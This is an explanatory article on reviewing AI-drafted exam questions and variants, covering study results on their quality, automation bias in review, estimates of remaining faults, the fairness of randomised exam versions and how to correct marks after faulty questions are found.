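The instructor also removed an invented claim about Tesla's share price and a reference to Black Friday, which some international students might not know. These corrections led to a checklist of three questions: Are the numbers realistic? Does the question contain hidden assumptions or ambiguities? Could some students find the context unfamiliar or biased? The list suits open-ended data analysis, but a multiple-choice exam would also need its answer key and distractors checked.

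For every 15 to 20 minutes ChatGPT took to generate text, the instructor spent about twice as long reviewing and changing it. Review took relatively less time once the instructor added the corrections to the prompts. Burke recommends small batches because checking facts takes a lot of work.

Burke describes the finished versions as matched in difficulty, but the evidence for this is weak. Average grades did not differ significantly from spring 2024, when the instructor wrote the exams without AI (p = 0.55 in one course and 0.86 in the other). However, the two years had different students, and similar averages across years don't show that the versions within one year were equally hard.

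The final prompt allowed ChatGPT to choose the standard deviation, beta or the VIX as the measure of volatility. A student can calculate a standard deviation from one company's share prices. Beta also requires prices for the whole market, and the VIX is an index of the volatility investors expect in American shares. An instructor who reads one version at a time could easily miss such differences, so instructors should also compare all variants of each question side by side.

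### How edited questions performed in Singapore

*Human-Edited Generative AI-Assisted Multiple-Choice Questions in Postgraduate Family Medicine* offers a useful test of AI-drafted questions that have been reviewed. ChatGPT-5.1 drafted 30 questions, and educators reviewed and edited each one before a final check. Educators also wrote 30 questions on the same topics, and the team reviewed those too. In early 2026, 73 doctors preparing for a national exam answered all 60 five-option questions without knowing which ones ChatGPT had drafted.

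| | Edited AI questions | Educators' questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average score out of 30 | 19.1 | 21.1 |
| Mean difficulty (proportion correct) | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Mean discrimination | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| Questions with negative discrimination | 6 | 3 |
| Reliability | 0.38 | 0.60 |
| Questions where at least three distractors attracted almost no one | 17 | 13 |
| Questions with a distractor that attracted stronger doctors | 14 | 9 |

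The doctors scored about two marks lower on the edited AI questions (95% interval 1.2 to 2.7 marks), so these questions were not too easy. However, 60 questions are too few to show that edited AI questions are generally harder.

The edited AI questions were worse than the educators' at separating stronger doctors from weaker ones. It would take an estimated 116 questions like the edited AI ones to reach a reliability of 0.70, compared with 48 like the educators'. Removing one bad question, on ethics, raised the AI set's reliability from 0.38 to 0.45.

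The evidence is less certain than the table may suggest. The difference in discrimination had a p-value of 0.04, above the stricter threshold of 0.025 that the researchers set because they were testing two measures. The differences in distractors could easily be due to chance. Still, all these results point in the same direction, and five of the six AI questions with negative discrimination had at least three distractors that hardly anyone chose.

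The researchers suggest that editors may tend to focus on whether the medicine is correct, the key is defensible and the wording is clear. Their workflow included a check that distractors reflected real misconceptions, so a general instruction to look at the distractors may not be enough. Instructors who have students' wrong answers from earlier years can use those instead of guessing which mistakes are common.

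### Why approval is weak evidence

AI-written text is usually fluent, which can make a question look better than it is. The pathology reviewers rated the questions they discarded 4.5 out of 5 for clarity on average, compared with 4.8 for those they kept unchanged, so clarity was not much help in telling good questions from bad ones.

Instructors can also misjudge how hard a question is. In *LLMs in the Classroom* (2025), a university instructor had ChatGPT write alternatives to existing quiz and exam questions. The instructor checked each one twice and accepted it only if it seemed to match the original in quality and effort. For five questions, ChatGPT produced nothing acceptable after many attempts. Students averaged 74% on the accepted AI-written questions and 83% on the instructor's own.

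Discrimination is even harder to judge by reading the questions. In *Comparing Human- and ChatGPT-Generated Multiple-Choice Questions in Athletic Training Education* (2025), 93 faculty members rated ten AI-written questions about as highly as ten human-written ones. When 11 students answered them, three of the AI-written questions had negative discrimination and none of the human-written ones did. With so few students, this could be chance. The comparison also favoured the human-written questions, which the researchers had chosen partly for their good discrimination on an earlier exam. However, the lecturers in the PREPARE study made a similar misjudgement, and the evidence for it came from far more students.

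Professional test developers also miss many problems. *Automated item evaluation* (2026) covers 52,759 English and mathematics questions for state school tests. The developers rejected 34% of them in total, but only 14% before field testing, the stage when students first try the questions. About 23% of the questions that reached field testing were therefore rejected during it or later. Some were rejected for reasons unrelated to their content, such as data problems, so the 23% figure overstates what the reviewers missed.

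Reviewers may also show automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes as relying too much on automated output and discounting information that contradicts it. The bias appears to vary with the task, the interface design and whether people are accountable for the result. The report suggests that accurate expectations of how a system performs may help. For exam review, this could mean telling reviewers how many faults earlier batches contained and having a named person sign off each question. Solving each question before seeing the answer key should also help, because reviewers must then reach an independent judgement.

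It is unclear how much these measures would improve the review of exam questions. Moore and Diana discuss a study by Menze and colleagues (2026) in which 19 teachers wrote 152 questions, and those written with AI support had more apparent writing flaws. Automation bias is only one possible explanation, because the teachers did the tasks in a fixed order and chose whether to edit, and the automated flaw labels were imperfect.

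There is also little evidence on how quickly reviewers tire when they read AI-written exam questions. Reviewers may find it harder to stay alert as models improve and faults become rarer. Moore and Diana call for experiments that compare unaided review with several forms of AI assistance. They also call for experts to check questions that raised no warning, to estimate how many faults go undetected.

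Instructors can test themselves by having a colleague add questions with known faults to the drafts. *Analytics for Quality Assurance for Item Pools (AQuAP)* (2026) describes a similar check for large question banks, using questions of known quality, and suggests extra training for reviewers who approve everything. A reviewer who finds 16 of 20 planted faults has an estimated success rate of 80%, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 56% to 94%.

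### A second reviewer or a second AI model

A second reviewer can catch what the first missed, especially if they solve the questions without seeing the first reviewer's comments. A teaching assistant may be a better choice than a senior colleague, because the assistant is more likely to know what the lectures covered. Song and Weber also recommend having students think aloud as they answer. A former student could do this, since they no longer have to take the exam, and their reasoning might reveal that a cue gives the answer away.

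A second AI model can check questions more cheaply than a human reviewer. The simplest method is to have the model answer every question without the key, and then recheck any question where its answer differs from the key. Moore and Diana report that Gérard and colleagues (2026) tried a version of this check on clinical pharmacology questions. It flagged a question when two models gave the same answer but the key had a different one. It caught 6 of 17 problematic questions (35.3%) and wrongly flagged 5 of 70 sound ones. A flag was therefore a good reason to recheck a question, but questions without one could easily be faulty too.

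AI checkers also tend to miss questions that are correct but unsuitable. Moore and Diana also review a study by Wu, Ji and colleagues (2026) in which GPT-4 checked dental questions for faults. It found all seven duplicates, but only one of six wrong or missing answers and one of 23 off-topic questions. Newer models should do better, but none can determine what a course covered without the course materials.

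High accuracy figures for automated question checkers can be misleading. SAQUET, which checks for 19 writing flaws, agreed with human experts on 94.1% of its decisions. Moore and Diana calculate that a program that flagged nothing would have scored 93.1%, because most questions had few of the flaws.

A checking model is also likely to miss an error that it would make itself. If both models learned an outdated medical guideline from their training data, the second will confirm the first one's wrong key. This is more likely when a model checks its own work, as in the final step of the procedure that Isley and colleagues used.

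*Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026) provides some evidence about review by AI models, though it is indirect because checking exam questions is not quite the same task as solving problems. A model answered 52 of 100 problems correctly without review and 58 after reviewing its own answers, an improvement that could be due to chance. With a reviewer from another model family, it answered 64 correctly, while a weak reviewer made no difference. The reviewer's ability may matter as much as its different training.

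Perich and Rajasekhar (2026) relied entirely on automated checks in *A Cross-Disciplinary Study Evaluating the Effectiveness of GenAI created Multiple Choice Questions*. At the textbook publisher zyBooks, they had GPT-4.1-mini write 1,252 questions. The same model then inferred each section's learning objectives and judged whether the questions matched them, while SAQUET checked for writing flaws. They describe the 77.7% that passed as ready for the classroom. But Moore and Diana's figures show that SAQUET is poor at detecting a second correct answer, one of the most harmful faults an exam question can have.

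Automated checks are useful as a first filter, but instructors still need to review the questions that pass. In *Personalized AI Practice Replicates Learning Rate Regularity at Scale*, a panel of models rejected about 36% of the drafts. Teachers then rated 446 of the exercises that passed and found problems with 13.5%. They marked 5.6% as confusing, 3.6% as having several valid answers and 2.2% as factually wrong.

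### How many faults remain

Suppose an exam has 40 questions with 20 variants of each, or 800 variants in all. Suppose also that 11% of the drafts are faulty, the share Wu and Ismaili found unsolvable in their physics study, and that the instructor catches and properly repairs 80% of the faults. The 80% is an assumption, because no study described here measures how many faults an instructor catches in AI-written exam questions.

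The bank starts with 88 faulty variants and keeps 0.11 × 0.20 × 800 = 17.6, or about 18. Each question a student receives then has a 2.2% chance of being faulty. If faults occur independently, the chance that a student's 40-question exam contains at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.022)^40 = 0.59.

About 59% of students would get at least one faulty question, though not all the same one. If all students took the same 40-question exam instead, there would be a 59% chance that the whole class got at least one faulty question.

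A second reviewer who catches 80% of the remaining faults would reduce the chance that at least one faulty question remains to 16%. If the second reviewer tends to overlook the same things as the first and catches only half of the remaining faults, the chance falls to 36%. With better drafts, of which only 2% are faulty, one reviewer who catches 80% of the faults leaves a 15% chance.

Reviewing all 800 variants would take 120 hours at the nine minutes per question recorded in Hong Kong. Variants of the same question should be faster to review, but even at three minutes each they would take 40 hours. An instructor could save time by reading a sample, or by reviewing only the rule that generates each question's variants, such as a formula and the limits on its numbers.

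How well these shortcuts work depends on where the faults come from. A wrong formula spoils all 20 variants, while an ambiguous story may spoil just one. Suppose half of the 88 faulty variants come from bad rules and half have isolated faults. Suppose also that the instructor catches 80% of each kind in the material they review, and that an instructor who misses a bad rule misses it in every variant.

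| What the instructor reviews | Amount to review | Faulty variants left | Average per student's exam |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every variant | 800 variants | 18 | 0.9 |
| Five variants of each question | 200 variants | 44 | 2.2 |
| The generating rules only | 40 rules | 53 | 2.6 |

Sampling works well for finding bad rules, because the fault appears in every variant, but it often misses isolated faults. If two of a question's 20 variants are faulty in different ways, an instructor who reads five has only a 37% chance of finding either. When a sample reveals an isolated fault, the instructor should read the other 15 variants.

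For calculation questions whose variants share a common rule, the instructor can review the rule carefully and have a program check that each variant's key follows from the formula, no distractor equals the key, and all values are within realistic limits. The instructor then needs to read only the wording of each variant. If an LLM wrote each variant separately, there is no common rule, so the instructor needs to review every variant in full.

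The simplest solution is often to make fewer variants. With four per question instead of 20, the bank has 160 variants, and reviewing them all at nine minutes each takes 24 hours instead of 120. The chance that a student gets a faulty question stays the same, but each variant goes to five times as many students. This makes a fault easier to spot from their answers, but it also makes it easier for students to pass on answers.

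## How much a student's score depends on the version drawn

Students who take the same exam at different times can tell one another what was on it. Instructors hand out different versions mainly to make such tips less useful. But some versions may be harder than others, even if every question is correct and covers course material.

### Why instructors randomise

Large courses often can't seat everyone at once, so students choose a time within an exam period of several days. Chen, West and Zilles (2018), in *How Much Randomization is Needed to Deter Collaborative Cheating on Asynchronous Exams?*, measured how much students gained from tips about such exams. They analysed 13 computer-based exams in an engineering course with 425 students. Some of the exam problems had also appeared in the homework, which students could keep practising. The researchers classified students as cheaters if, after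 the first classmates had taken the exam, they concentrated so heavily on these problems that coincidence was very unlikely. On average, 5.5% of students met this criterion.

The tips worked even though the software gave every student different numbers. When everyone got the same problem with different numbers, the suspected cheaters had an advantage of about 13 percentage points, after adjusting for how both groups did on problems that had not been in the homework. When the software drew one of two problems for each student, the advantage fell to about 3 points. With four problems to draw from, it was about 2 points, which could be due to chance.

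Changing the numbers in a problem changes the answer but not the method, so a student who knows which problem is coming can still practise it. With more problems in the pool, the suspected cheaters found out about fewer of them and probably also had more to remember. The result for two problems may be too favourable, because other students averaged 89% on those problems, which left the cheaters little room to do better. On the other hand, sharing problems between homework and exams made cheating easier than it would be with secret questions.

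A bigger uncertainty is whether these findings apply to AI-written variants. The pools in this study contained different problems, whereas the 20 friction problems described earlier all use the same two equations. A student who hears that the exam has a friction problem with an angled force can prepare for all 20, so changing the story may give little more protection than changing the numbers. Liu and colleagues avoided this by letting everyone practise on the complete banks beforehand, so a tip revealed little. They argue that memorising a large bank takes more effort than learning the physics.

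Tips may also matter less across a whole class than for the few students who seek them out. Silva, West and Zilles (2020) found that students who took non-programming exams asynchronously scored only 3% higher on average, and that randomised questions reduced this advantage. But randomising does not stop a student at home from looking up the answer or asking a chatbot.

### Fairness before and after the draw

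In *Fair Grading Algorithms for Randomized Exams*, Chen, Hartline and Zoeter (2023) compare a student's mark with the score that student could expect on the whole question bank. An exam is fair before the draw (ex ante) if the student's expected score, averaged over all possible versions, equals this benchmark. It is fair after the draw (ex post) if the student's expected score on the version they received also equals the benchmark.

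Suppose a bank has four questions, and a student has a 90%, 80%, 60% and 50% chance of answering them correctly. The student would average 70% on the whole bank. The exam draws two of these questions at random, and the mark is the percentage correct.

| Student's chances on the two questions | Expected score |
| --- | --- |
| 90% and 80% | 85% |
| 90% and 60% | 75% |
| 90% and 50% | 70% |
| 80% and 60% | 70% |
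| 80% and 50% | 65% |
| 60% and 50% | 55% |

The exam is fair before the draw, because the six versions are equally likely and the student's expected score averages 70% across them. After the draw, it is fair only if the student gets one of the two versions with an expected score of 70%. The worst draw lowers the student's expected score by 15 points.

Chen, Hartline and Zoeter prove that plain averaging, the usual way of marking such exams, is always fair before the draw if every question is equally likely to appear. Each question then carries equal weight in a student's expected score, which therefore equals the student's average over the whole question bank. This is a weak guarantee because it holds even when the questions differ in difficulty. An exam that gave one student in ten an impossible version would also meet it, as long as every student had the same chance of drawing that version.

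To see how much the draw could matter, the researchers fitted a Rasch model to results from 35 students who had all answered the same 22 questions, then simulated exams in which each student got ten of the questions at random. The unluckiest student's expected score was about 13% away from the benchmark, probably enough to change a letter grade. Adjusting the marks afterwards can reduce such differences, and so can drawing from groups of similar questions, which the simulated exams did not do.

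### Calculating the effect of the draw

The effect depends on how much the variants of each question differ and on how many questions the exam has. Let σ be the standard deviation of the proportions correct among a question's variants, and K the number of questions. If the software draws each variant separately, the variances add up, so the expected number of correct answers has a variance of Kσ² across versions. Dividing by K to get the average score divides the variance by K²:

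variance of the expected score = Kσ² ÷ K² = σ² ÷ K

standard deviation of the expected score = σ ÷ √K

In the physics banks described earlier, σ averaged 0.154, and each midterm had seven problems. The standard deviation of version difficulty is therefore 0.154 ÷ √7 = 0.058, or about 6 points out of 100. About one student in 20 would get a version more than 11 points easier or harder than average.

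This figure is too high, because it still includes the chance variation described earlier. If n students answer a variant and each has a probability p of being right, chance adds a variance of p(1 − p) ÷ n. With p = 0.71 and about ten students per variant, the calculation becomes:

- observed variance: 0.154² = 0.0237
- variance from chance: 0.71 × 0.29 ÷ 10 = 0.0206
- real σ: √(0.0237 − 0.0206) = 0.056
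- effect on the expected score: 0.056 ÷ √7 = 0.021

The draw therefore moves a typical student's expected score by about 2 points instead of 6. This estimate is rough because it depends on the difference between two similar numbers. With 12 students per variant instead of 10, σ would be 0.08 and the effect about 3 points. The earlier bank-by-bank estimate of σ, 7 or 8 points, also gives an effect of nearly 3 points.

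An effect of 2 or 3 points is small compared with the luck involved in answering seven questions. If a student has a 71% chance of answering each one correctly, that luck alone gives their score a standard deviation of 17 points. The effect of the draw would also shrink over a semester, to between 1 and 2 points across the 20 problems that Liu and colleagues analysed from the three midterms. Students may still object to the draw more than to other kinds of luck, because the instructor chose to introduce it.

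The formula works only if each question's variant is drawn independently of the others. An instructor who asks an LLM to write "version B" of a whole exam may get longer stories or more awkward numbers throughout. In the worst case, all seven questions would be harder by the same amount, and the effect would equal σ, or 6 to 8 points. It is safer to build a separate bank for each question and have the exam software draw a variant from each.

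### Why a non-significant test does not establish equality

A significance test can miss a real difference between two variants, or between AI-written and human-written questions, unless many students answer each one.

Take a variant that 78% of students would answer correctly and another that 63% would. They are 15 points apart, which is a typical gap between an easier and a harder variant if σ is 7.5 points. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level, the number of students needed per variant is roughly

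n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.78 × 0.22 + 0.63 × 0.37) ÷ 0.15² ≈ 140.

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. An instructor with four variants of each question would need about 560 students.

Fisher's exact test, which Liu and colleagues used, would detect this difference only about 4% of the time with ten students per variant. A confidence interval for the difference is more informative. If seven out of ten students answer each of two variants correctly, the 95% interval runs from about −40 to +40 percentage points, so the variants could be equally difficult or one could be far harder.

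### Simulated exams from two computing courses

*Are We Fair?*, by Fowler, Smith and colleagues, used real exam results to estimate how much the draw of questions affected scores in two University of Illinois courses that built their exams from question pools. One was an introductory Python course for students not majoring in computer science, whose midterms typically had 20 to 30 questions. The other was a data structures course for computer science students.

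The researchers fitted an item response model that allows partial credit, then generated 100 random versions of each exam and simulated every student taking each version 500 times. They calculated two measures for each student:

- The mean absolute deviation is the average distance, in percentage points, between the student's expected score on a version and that student's average over all versions.
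- The SS ratio is the share of the variation in the student's simulated scores that remains when the version stays the same. At 100%, the version makes no difference. At 0%, it determines the score completely.

| Course and semester | Mean absolute deviation | SS ratio |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Python, autumn 2019 | 4.65 points | 32.4% |
| Python, spring 2020 | 2.28 points | 69.3% |
| Python, autumn 2020 | 2.37 points | 71.4% |
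| Data structures, spring 2019 | 2.77 points | 90.6% |

The deviation in the Python course was largest on two exams in autumn 2019, at slightly above 5 points. Fowler and colleagues consider this reasonably fair because it is less than half a letter grade. But the deviation is an average over versions, and some are further off. If the differences follow a normal distribution, an average deviation of 5 points means about one version in 20 is more than 12 points too easy or too hard for a given student. In that first semester, the version also explained about two-thirds of the variation in a student's simulated scores.

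The SS ratio can be misleading by itself, because it is high whenever luck in answering plays a large part. By the calculation above, the seven-question physics exams would have an SS ratio of about 97% or 98%, partly because such short exams are imprecise. In the data structures course, the average ratio was above 90%, yet the deviation reached 19 points for some students on one programming exam. Fowler and colleagues attribute this deviation to the small number of questions and to the model, which treats a student who got everything right as nearly perfect. Instructors should therefore look at the deviation in points first.

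All these results come from simulations, so they depend on how well the model describes the students. They suggest that when people assemble the question pool, the version drawn commonly changes a student's score by a few points.

### How equal human-written variants are

AI-written variants can be useful even if they aren't perfectly equal in difficulty. They should be compared with the variants instructors write themselves, which are often unequal too.

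In *Issues of Question Equivalence in Online Exam Pools*, Goolsby-Cole, Bass and colleagues (2023) checked their own exam pools in physiology, chemistry and physics courses with 90 to more than 300 students per section. Only about 70% of the questions were statistically similar in difficulty. That is close to the 15 of 20 for the AI-written physics banks, but the subjects differed and the AI-written banks had few answers per variant, so the comparison is weak evidence about whether instructors or AI write better variants.

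Calculation questions that differed only in their numbers were usually about equally difficult. The largest unexpected differences were between conceptual questions that looked like mirror images of each other. When asked how doubling the sodium outside a cell would affect a nerve signal, 93% of students answered correctly, but only 37% did when asked about sodium inside the cell. Similarly, 91% correctly ordered the places oxygen diffuses through, but only 66% did so for carbon dioxide, which takes the same route in reverse. Definition questions could vary just as much in difficulty. More than 95% of students recognised the definition of basal metabolic rate, while 45% recognised that of standard metabolic rate.

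On a 20-question exam, getting the harder sodium question instead of the easier one would lower a student's expected score by 2.8 points. An LLM told to vary a concept could easily produce a similar pair, and an expert reviewer might approve both questions because the underlying science is the same. AI-written multiple-choice variants can also differ in their distractors, as they often did in the system Wu and Ismaili tested.

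Even small differences between variants can affect scores on programming questions. Butler, Challen and Xie, in *Data-Driven Investigation into Variants of Code Writing Questions*, studied seven questions with four human-written variants each. Around 200 students received each variant, so the study could detect much smaller differences than the physics course comparison could. Scores differed significantly for one question, which asked students to count the even, odd, positive or negative numbers in a list. Those who attempted the "odd" variant averaged 85%, compared with 90% to 92% for the others.

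The likely reason is how the Java programming language calculates remainders for negative numbers. Many beginners test whether a number is odd by checking that dividing it by 2 leaves a remainder of 1. In Java, −3 divided by 2 leaves a remainder of −1, so the test fails for negative odd numbers. The four solutions differ in only one line, and a reviewer comparing them would probably consider the variants equivalent.

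Butler and colleagues also estimated how long students spent on each variant and found significant differences for four of the seven questions. A variant that takes longer leaves students less time for the rest of the exam, which can lower their marks on other questions even if they do equally well on that one.

The numbers in a question can also affect its difficulty. *Same but different, but is it fair?* (Jordan, Jordan and Jordan, 2012), a study at the Open University in Britain, found that students asked for two significant figures were more likely to give 2.7 correctly than 2.0, presumably because some wrote just 2. Answers that needed rounding up were also harder than those that needed rounding down. An instructor who uses a program to choose the numbers can avoid these differences by excluding answers that end in zero and requiring all answers to round in the same direction.

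Jordan and colleagues also calculated how much these differences affected students' scores across whole Open University modules. For each student, they compared the average score on each variant received with the average for all variants of that question, then added up the differences. In one module with 1,508 students and 105 computer-marked questions, the draw changed the overall continuous assessment score by less than 0.5% either way. In the worst case, a module with 362 students, the change was about 5% either way. That module had fewer questions, gave them more weight and relied heavily on true/false and multiple-response questions, whose variants more often differed in difficulty.

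### What students think of different versions

Students value exam security, but they disagree about how much unfairness to accept for it. Emeka and Zilles (2020), in *Student Perceptions of Fairness and Security in Versioned Programming Exams*, surveyed the 453 students in a data structures course, and 335 replied. They had recently taken an exam with two programming questions, each drawn from six variants. For the first question, average scores on the easiest and hardest variants differed by 26%. If both questions carried equal marks, that gap was about 13% of the exam.

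Most respondents thought it was important for the instructor to prevent cheating, and almost a third gave this the highest rating on a seven-point scale. In written comments, 130 students said they were satisfied with the exam's security or fairness, 98 raised concerns about unfairness, and 33 did both. Some thought small differences in difficulty were reasonable if they made the exam more secure, while others objected in principle to students getting different questions.

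Students who got the hardest variant of the first question were about as likely to complain as those who got the easiest. The hardest variant asked them to write code to create the mirror image of a tree, and 16 of the 63 respondents who got it complained about unfairness without also praising the exam. So did 16 of the 55 who got the easiest variant. But students who complained had lower overall course marks than those who were satisfied.

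Emeka and Zilles suggest that struggling students may blame the draw to protect their self-esteem, or may really be more affected by it. The second explanation fits the Rasch model. If two variants are half a unit apart in difficulty, a student whose ability lies midway between them has a 56% chance of answering one correctly and a 44% chance on the other. The draw matters less for a student three units more able, whose chances are 96% and 94%.

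The survey probably understates dissatisfaction, because students who didn't reply had lower marks on average. It also suggests that complaints are a poor way to find unfair variants, since students see only their own version and may not know that another was easier. Instructors therefore need to check the results even if nobody complains.

Many students appreciated that the instructor told everyone in advance what kinds of questions to expect. Some said this made the exam fairer because it reduced the benefit of tips from classmates. Announcing the question types takes the instructor almost no effort and works with both AI-written and human-written variants.

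### Precautions before the exam

The formula above also shows how much different precautions help. The figures below are for a 20-question exam with σ = 7.5 points, except where a precaution changes one of these numbers.

| Design | Effect of the draw | Main drawback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A separate bank for every question | 1.7 points | Requires carefully matched variants |
| The same, with four variants per bank instead of 20 | 1.7 points | Easier for students to share answers |
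| Ten of the 20 questions common to everyone | 1.2 points | Tips work better on the common questions |
| Forty questions instead of 20 | 1.2 points | Takes longer to answer and write |
| Better-matched variants that halve σ | 0.8 points | Requires results from many students |
| Random questions from one large bank (σ = 20 points) | 4.5 points | Some students get a much harder exam |

Using fewer variants gives the instructor more answers to each one, although this alone does not reduce the effect. In a class of 240, four variants get 60 answers each, and the percentage correct for a variant has a standard error of about 6 points. With 20 variants, each gets 12 answers and the standard error is about 13 points. The engineering exams suggest that three or four variants can be enough for security if they differ enough that a tip about one gives little help with the others.

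Instructors can use past results to match variants more closely in difficulty. In the Python course, the average deviation fell by half after the first semester. Fowler and colleagues think this was largely because the instructor had removed questions that were unusually easy or hard. The course also moved online during the pandemic, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of removing those questions.

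Past results are an unreliable guide to a variant's difficulty when few students have answered it. In the physics example, only about 13% of the observed variance between variants reflected real differences in difficulty. A variant with an average score 20 points below its bank's average would therefore probably be only about 3 points harder than average. With 60 answers per variant, the best estimate would be nearly 10 points. Removing every low-scoring variant after one small exam would mostly remove variants that scored low by chance.

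New AI-written questions have no past results, and an LLM's predictions are too imprecise to replace them. Goolsby-Cole and colleagues suggest trying questions out in low-stakes quizzes first. In a course that publishes its question banks for practice, this reveals nothing students couldn't already see. The researchers also advise changing only one thing at a time, such as the numbers or the chemical reaction, which makes it easier to see why two variants differ in difficulty.

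Another approach is to generate many versions and discard the extreme ones. Sud, West and Zilles (2019), in *Reducing Difficulty Variance in Randomized Assessments*, did this with results from a large engineering course:

1. Divide past students into five groups by exam score and calculate each group's average on every question.
2. Generate 10,000 random exams and add up these averages to predict how each group would score on each exam.
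3. Discard any exam whose predicted score for at least one group is too far from that group's average over all the exams.

Using five groups matters because two questions with the same overall average can differ a great deal for weaker students. In the trial, the weakest groups had the most variation between versions and gained the most from the procedure. When Sud and colleagues set the limit at 0.4 standard deviations, the variation in difficulty fell by more than half, and a student's questions remained almost as hard to predict. Stricter limits quickly made the exams more predictable.

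The trial used a hypothetical exam of five questions, drawn from pools of three to eight questions that nobody had tried to match. Sud and colleagues also measured the improvement on the same student results they had used to choose the exams. A new class would probably benefit less, especially if only a few past students had answered each question.

Putting some of the same questions in every version reduces how much a student's score depends on the version drawn, because only the questions that vary contribute to that effect. Instructors can also use the common questions to check whether the students who received one version were stronger than those who received another, which is useful for adjusting marks afterwards. Common questions are best suited to exams that everyone takes at the same time, because when students take the exam on different days, a tip from an earlier student helps most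 with the questions that appear in every version.

### Why the University of Auckland refuses random selection

Universities disagree about whether to allow random draws. The University of Auckland prohibits giving each student a random set of questions from a bank, according to *Inspera question randomisation*, a guide to its exam software last updated in November 2023. The university accepts that random sets would reduce cheating. Its main objection is that nobody can guarantee that all the questions in a bank are similarly difficult, so some students could get a harder exam by chance. It considers this a problem even if every student gets the same number of easy, medium and hard questions.

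Other universities leave it to instructors to make the questions comparable. The University of Queensland's *Overview of Randomisation (Ultra)* suggests, as one design, giving each student 30 questions from a bank of 100, and reminds instructors to keep the questions equally difficult. Macquarie University's *Quick guide quiz exam configuration* (2021) recommends separate categories for each topic and level of difficulty.

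As the University of Auckland says, no instructor can guarantee that all versions are equally difficult, but how much they differ depends on the exam's design. In the 20-question example, the version drawn affects a student's score by 4.5 points when questions come from one large bank, compared with 1.7 points when they are matched variants. The university's rules allow something close to the second design. An instructor may, with caution, draw one question from a few similar ones if they carry the same marks.

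The university also objects that staff couldn't correct errors during the exam if every student had different questions. This applies to AI-written variants too. When students in the physics course asked about the ambiguous height in the stunt problem, the instructor could explain it to the whole class, but only about 12 of the roughly 240 students would have had that variant. If students take the exam at different times or online, the instructor needs a list of who received each variant and a way to message them before they finish.

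## Correcting marks after the exam

Students' answers can reveal faults that every reviewer missed. Instructors should correct faulty questions before comparing exam versions, because a question with a wrong answer key looks like a very hard one and makes its version seem harder than it was. Ideally, instructors should do both before releasing any marks, since students who have already seen a score will notice if it falls.

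### How a wrong key shows up in the answers

Suppose an LLM had written the earlier question about the chance of exactly two heads in three coin tosses, but marked A (1/8) as the correct answer instead of C (3/8). The table below uses invented data to show how 40 students might answer it in a 40-question exam, grouped by their scores on the other 39 questions.

| Students | A (recorded key) | B | C | D |
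| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top ten | 1 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Second ten | 1 | 0 | 7 | 2 |
| Third ten | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Bottom ten | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **Total** | 8 | 3 | 22 | 7 |
| **Average on the other 39** | 22.5 | 20.0 | 28.0 | 23.4 |

Only eight students chose the recorded key, fewer than the ten expected from blind guessing. They averaged 22.5 on the other questions, compared with 26.25 for everyone else. If the standard deviation of those scores is 5.5, the question's discrimination is

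(22.5 − 26.25) ÷ 5.5 × √(0.2 × 0.8) = −0.27.

The clearest sign is that nine of the top ten students agreed on C. With C as the key, the discrimination would be 0.50.

The negative value would be weak evidence by itself, because its 95% interval runs from about −0.54 to 0.04 and it could be due to chance. In a class of 40, a sound question with a true discrimination of 0.20 has about an 11% chance of showing a negative value, so an exam of 40 such questions would have about four negative values. An instructor who sees one should solve the question again and change the answer key only if the key is wrong.

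A question can also be hard without being faulty. If students answer a question correctly less often than they would by guessing, but its discrimination is positive, it may simply cover difficult material, according to VU Amsterdam's advice page for examiners, *How to deal with ‘bad’ questions in a multiple-choice test?*

### Faults that the usual statistics miss

A question with two correct answers is harder to detect than one with a wrong key. In the earlier question about a confidence interval, strong students could reasonably choose either B or D, so the discrimination of the recorded key could still look normal.

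Srisomsak, Sitticharoon and colleagues (2025), in *Detection of flawed multiple-choice questions in preclinical medical education*, studied exam corrections at a medical school in Bangkok. Staff flagged every question that fewer than 25% of students answered correctly or that had negative discrimination. They also looked at questions where students chose another option about as often as the key, or more often. Over six years, the school corrected 81 of 14,238 questions (0.6%), but these corrections affected a quarter of the exams.

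Of the 81 questions, 38 had more than one correct answer and 33 had a wrong answer key. The two numerical thresholds flagged 66 of the 77 corrected questions that had statistics. Ten of the 11 they missed had more than one correct answer. The real proportion missed may be higher, because a faulty question that showed none of the warning signs would probably have gone undetected.

Comparing how many students chose each option is therefore a useful addition to the two statistics. For questions with numerical answers, the instructor can list the wrong answers and look for repeats. In the earlier problem about a dog pulling a sled, several answers of 107.53 N would show that some students had pictured the rope sloping downward.

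All these signs are less reliable when students get different versions of a question. *The pearls and pitfalls of setting high-quality multiple choice questions* suggests that statistics for individual questions ideally need 25 or more candidates, but each variant may have only ten. With ten answers, a sound question with a true discrimination of 0.20 has about a 30% chance of showing a negative value. If the variants share a formula, the instructor can pool their results to look for an error in it. If they were written separately, it is safer to re-solve every variant in which another option was more popular than the key.

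### Rescoring, dropping the question or giving everyone the mark

The best remedy depends on whether the question has a correct answer. The coin question does, so the instructor can change the key to C and rescore it. The table shows how each remedy would affect the marks of students who got 30 of the other 39 questions right.

| Remedy | Chose C (correct) | Chose A (recorded key) | Chose B or D |
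| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No correction | 75.0% | 77.5% | 75.0% |
| Rescore with C as the key | 77.5% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| Rescore, but let A keep the mark | 77.5% | 77.5% | 75.0% |
| Drop the question | 76.9% | 76.9% | 76.9% |
| Give everyone the mark | 77.5% | 77.5% | 77.5% |

Only rescoring with C as the key rewards exactly the students who knew the answer. VU Amsterdam recommends letting students keep marks they received under the wrong key, so that the correction doesn't penalise them. This makes sense if the instructor has already released the marks. Before then, students have no marks to lose, so there is less reason to reward a wrong answer. If a question has two correct answers, the instructor can accept both and still mark the others wrong.

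If a question has no correct answer, or students can't solve it as written, the instructor can either drop it or give everyone the mark. Dropping it has the same effect as giving each student a fraction of a mark equal to their average on the other questions. A student with 30 of 39 marks on the other questions effectively receives 0.77 of a mark, and one with 15 of 39 receives 0.38. Giving everyone the full mark therefore helps weaker students more than dropping the question does.

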